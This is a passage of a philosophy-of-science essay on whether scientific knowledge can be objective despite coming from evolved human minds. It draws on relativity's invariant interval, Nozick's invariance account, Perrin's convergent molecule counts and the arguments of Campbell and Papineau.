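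Relativity is the standard example. *Objectivity Between Perspectives* (2026) explains that two physicists in relative motion may disagree about the length of a rod, the time between two events and sometimes even which event came first. They agree about the speed of light and about a quantity called the spacetime interval, whose square is *c*²*t*² − *x*², where *t* is the time and *x* the distance between two events. Suppose a clock ticks twice on a ship travelling past Earth at 0.8*c*. On board, the ticks are 3 seconds apart and happen in the same place, so the square of the interval is 3² − 0² = 9, if we measure distance in light-seconds. The Lorentz transformation shows that people on Earth find the ticks 5 seconds and 4 light-seconds apart, and 5² − 4² is also 9.

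Nozick's proposal makes objectivity a matter of degree, because a fact can stay the same under some changes of viewpoint but not others. Grass and a ripe tomato look different in color to most people, but they may not to someone who can't tell red from green. The difference in the wavelengths they reflect is the same for both viewers, because anyone can read it from an instrument. Scientists also choose some conventions, such as their units. Debs and Redhead (2007), in *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention*, argue that physics can depend on such conventions and still represent reality objectively.

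The difficulty is deciding which changes of viewpoint matter. The Lorentz transformation converts one physicist's measurements into another's, but both physicists may have human minds. A Kantian can therefore accept relativity's whole account of the interval and still hold that it describes only things as they appear to us. Ruling this out by Nozick's method would require a way to convert human concepts into those of every other possible knower, which nobody has.

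It matters what we want knowledge to be independent of. Excellent evidence shows that much of it doesn't depend on any one person's mind. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance. The methods relied on things as different as the movement of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactivity, yet their results roughly agreed. That agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if it came from the quirks of one observer or one method.

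Evidence also suggests that knowledge can be independent of at least some parts of human cognitive structure. Physicists accept the relativistic formula for adding speeds although it conflicts with human intuition, so intuition can't be why they believe it. People also don't need all the human senses to understand physics. Nicholas Saunderson, who had been blind since infancy, became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on Isaac Newton's theory of light. This supports Nagel's claim that a creature without our senses could understand physics, but Saunderson still reasoned as humans do, and we have no similar evidence about creatures that reason in a completely different way.

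Campbell argues that knowledge without any cognitive structure is impossible. No experiment could show otherwise, because whoever ran it would have such a structure. He compares knowledge to a mosaic of a street, in which the size and colour of the stones always affect the picture. Smaller stones give a better picture, but there can be no picture without stones. He seems right that having knowledge requires a cognitive structure, but this doesn't settle whether the truth of that knowledge depends on the structure. If the mosaic shows three houses and the street has three, the mosaic is right about the number of houses, and a painting that showed three would be equally right.

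### Evolved minds as makers and readers of the tools

An obvious objection is that people still use their evolved minds to design the instruments, write the equations, read the dials and decide which criticisms are good. If those minds have faults, the tools may have them too.

Papineau considers a version of this worry, that we can check our methods of forming beliefs only by using the same methods, and so will always approve of them. He replies that we sometimes find fault with a method, either because its results conflict with another's or because of what we know about causes. He distrusts newspaper horoscopes, for instance, without having counted how many came true, because he sees no way for the stars to have such effects.

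The tools also require less of our minds than the objection suggests. An astronomer can't perceive radio waves, but she only has to see whether a line on a screen goes up or down. Campbell notes that early scientists persuaded one another with demonstrations that anyone could see or touch, using the same sort of objects that adults point to when they teach a child to speak. Natural selection would have favoured accuracy about such things. An instrument can therefore turn a question about the very small or the very distant into one about the mesocosm, where our judgement is best.

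The objection is stronger when it comes to thinking of explanations. Campbell points out that any set of observations is compatible with endlessly many theories, and that scientists eliminate only the few that somebody has suggested and taken seriously. If human minds all tend to overlook the same possibility, better telescopes won't make anyone think of it, though they may still show that something is wrong. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Nobody could explain this properly until 1915, when Einstein did so with the idea that matter curves space and time. But if a false theory predicted everything that humans could ever observe, no observation would warn them that it was wrong.
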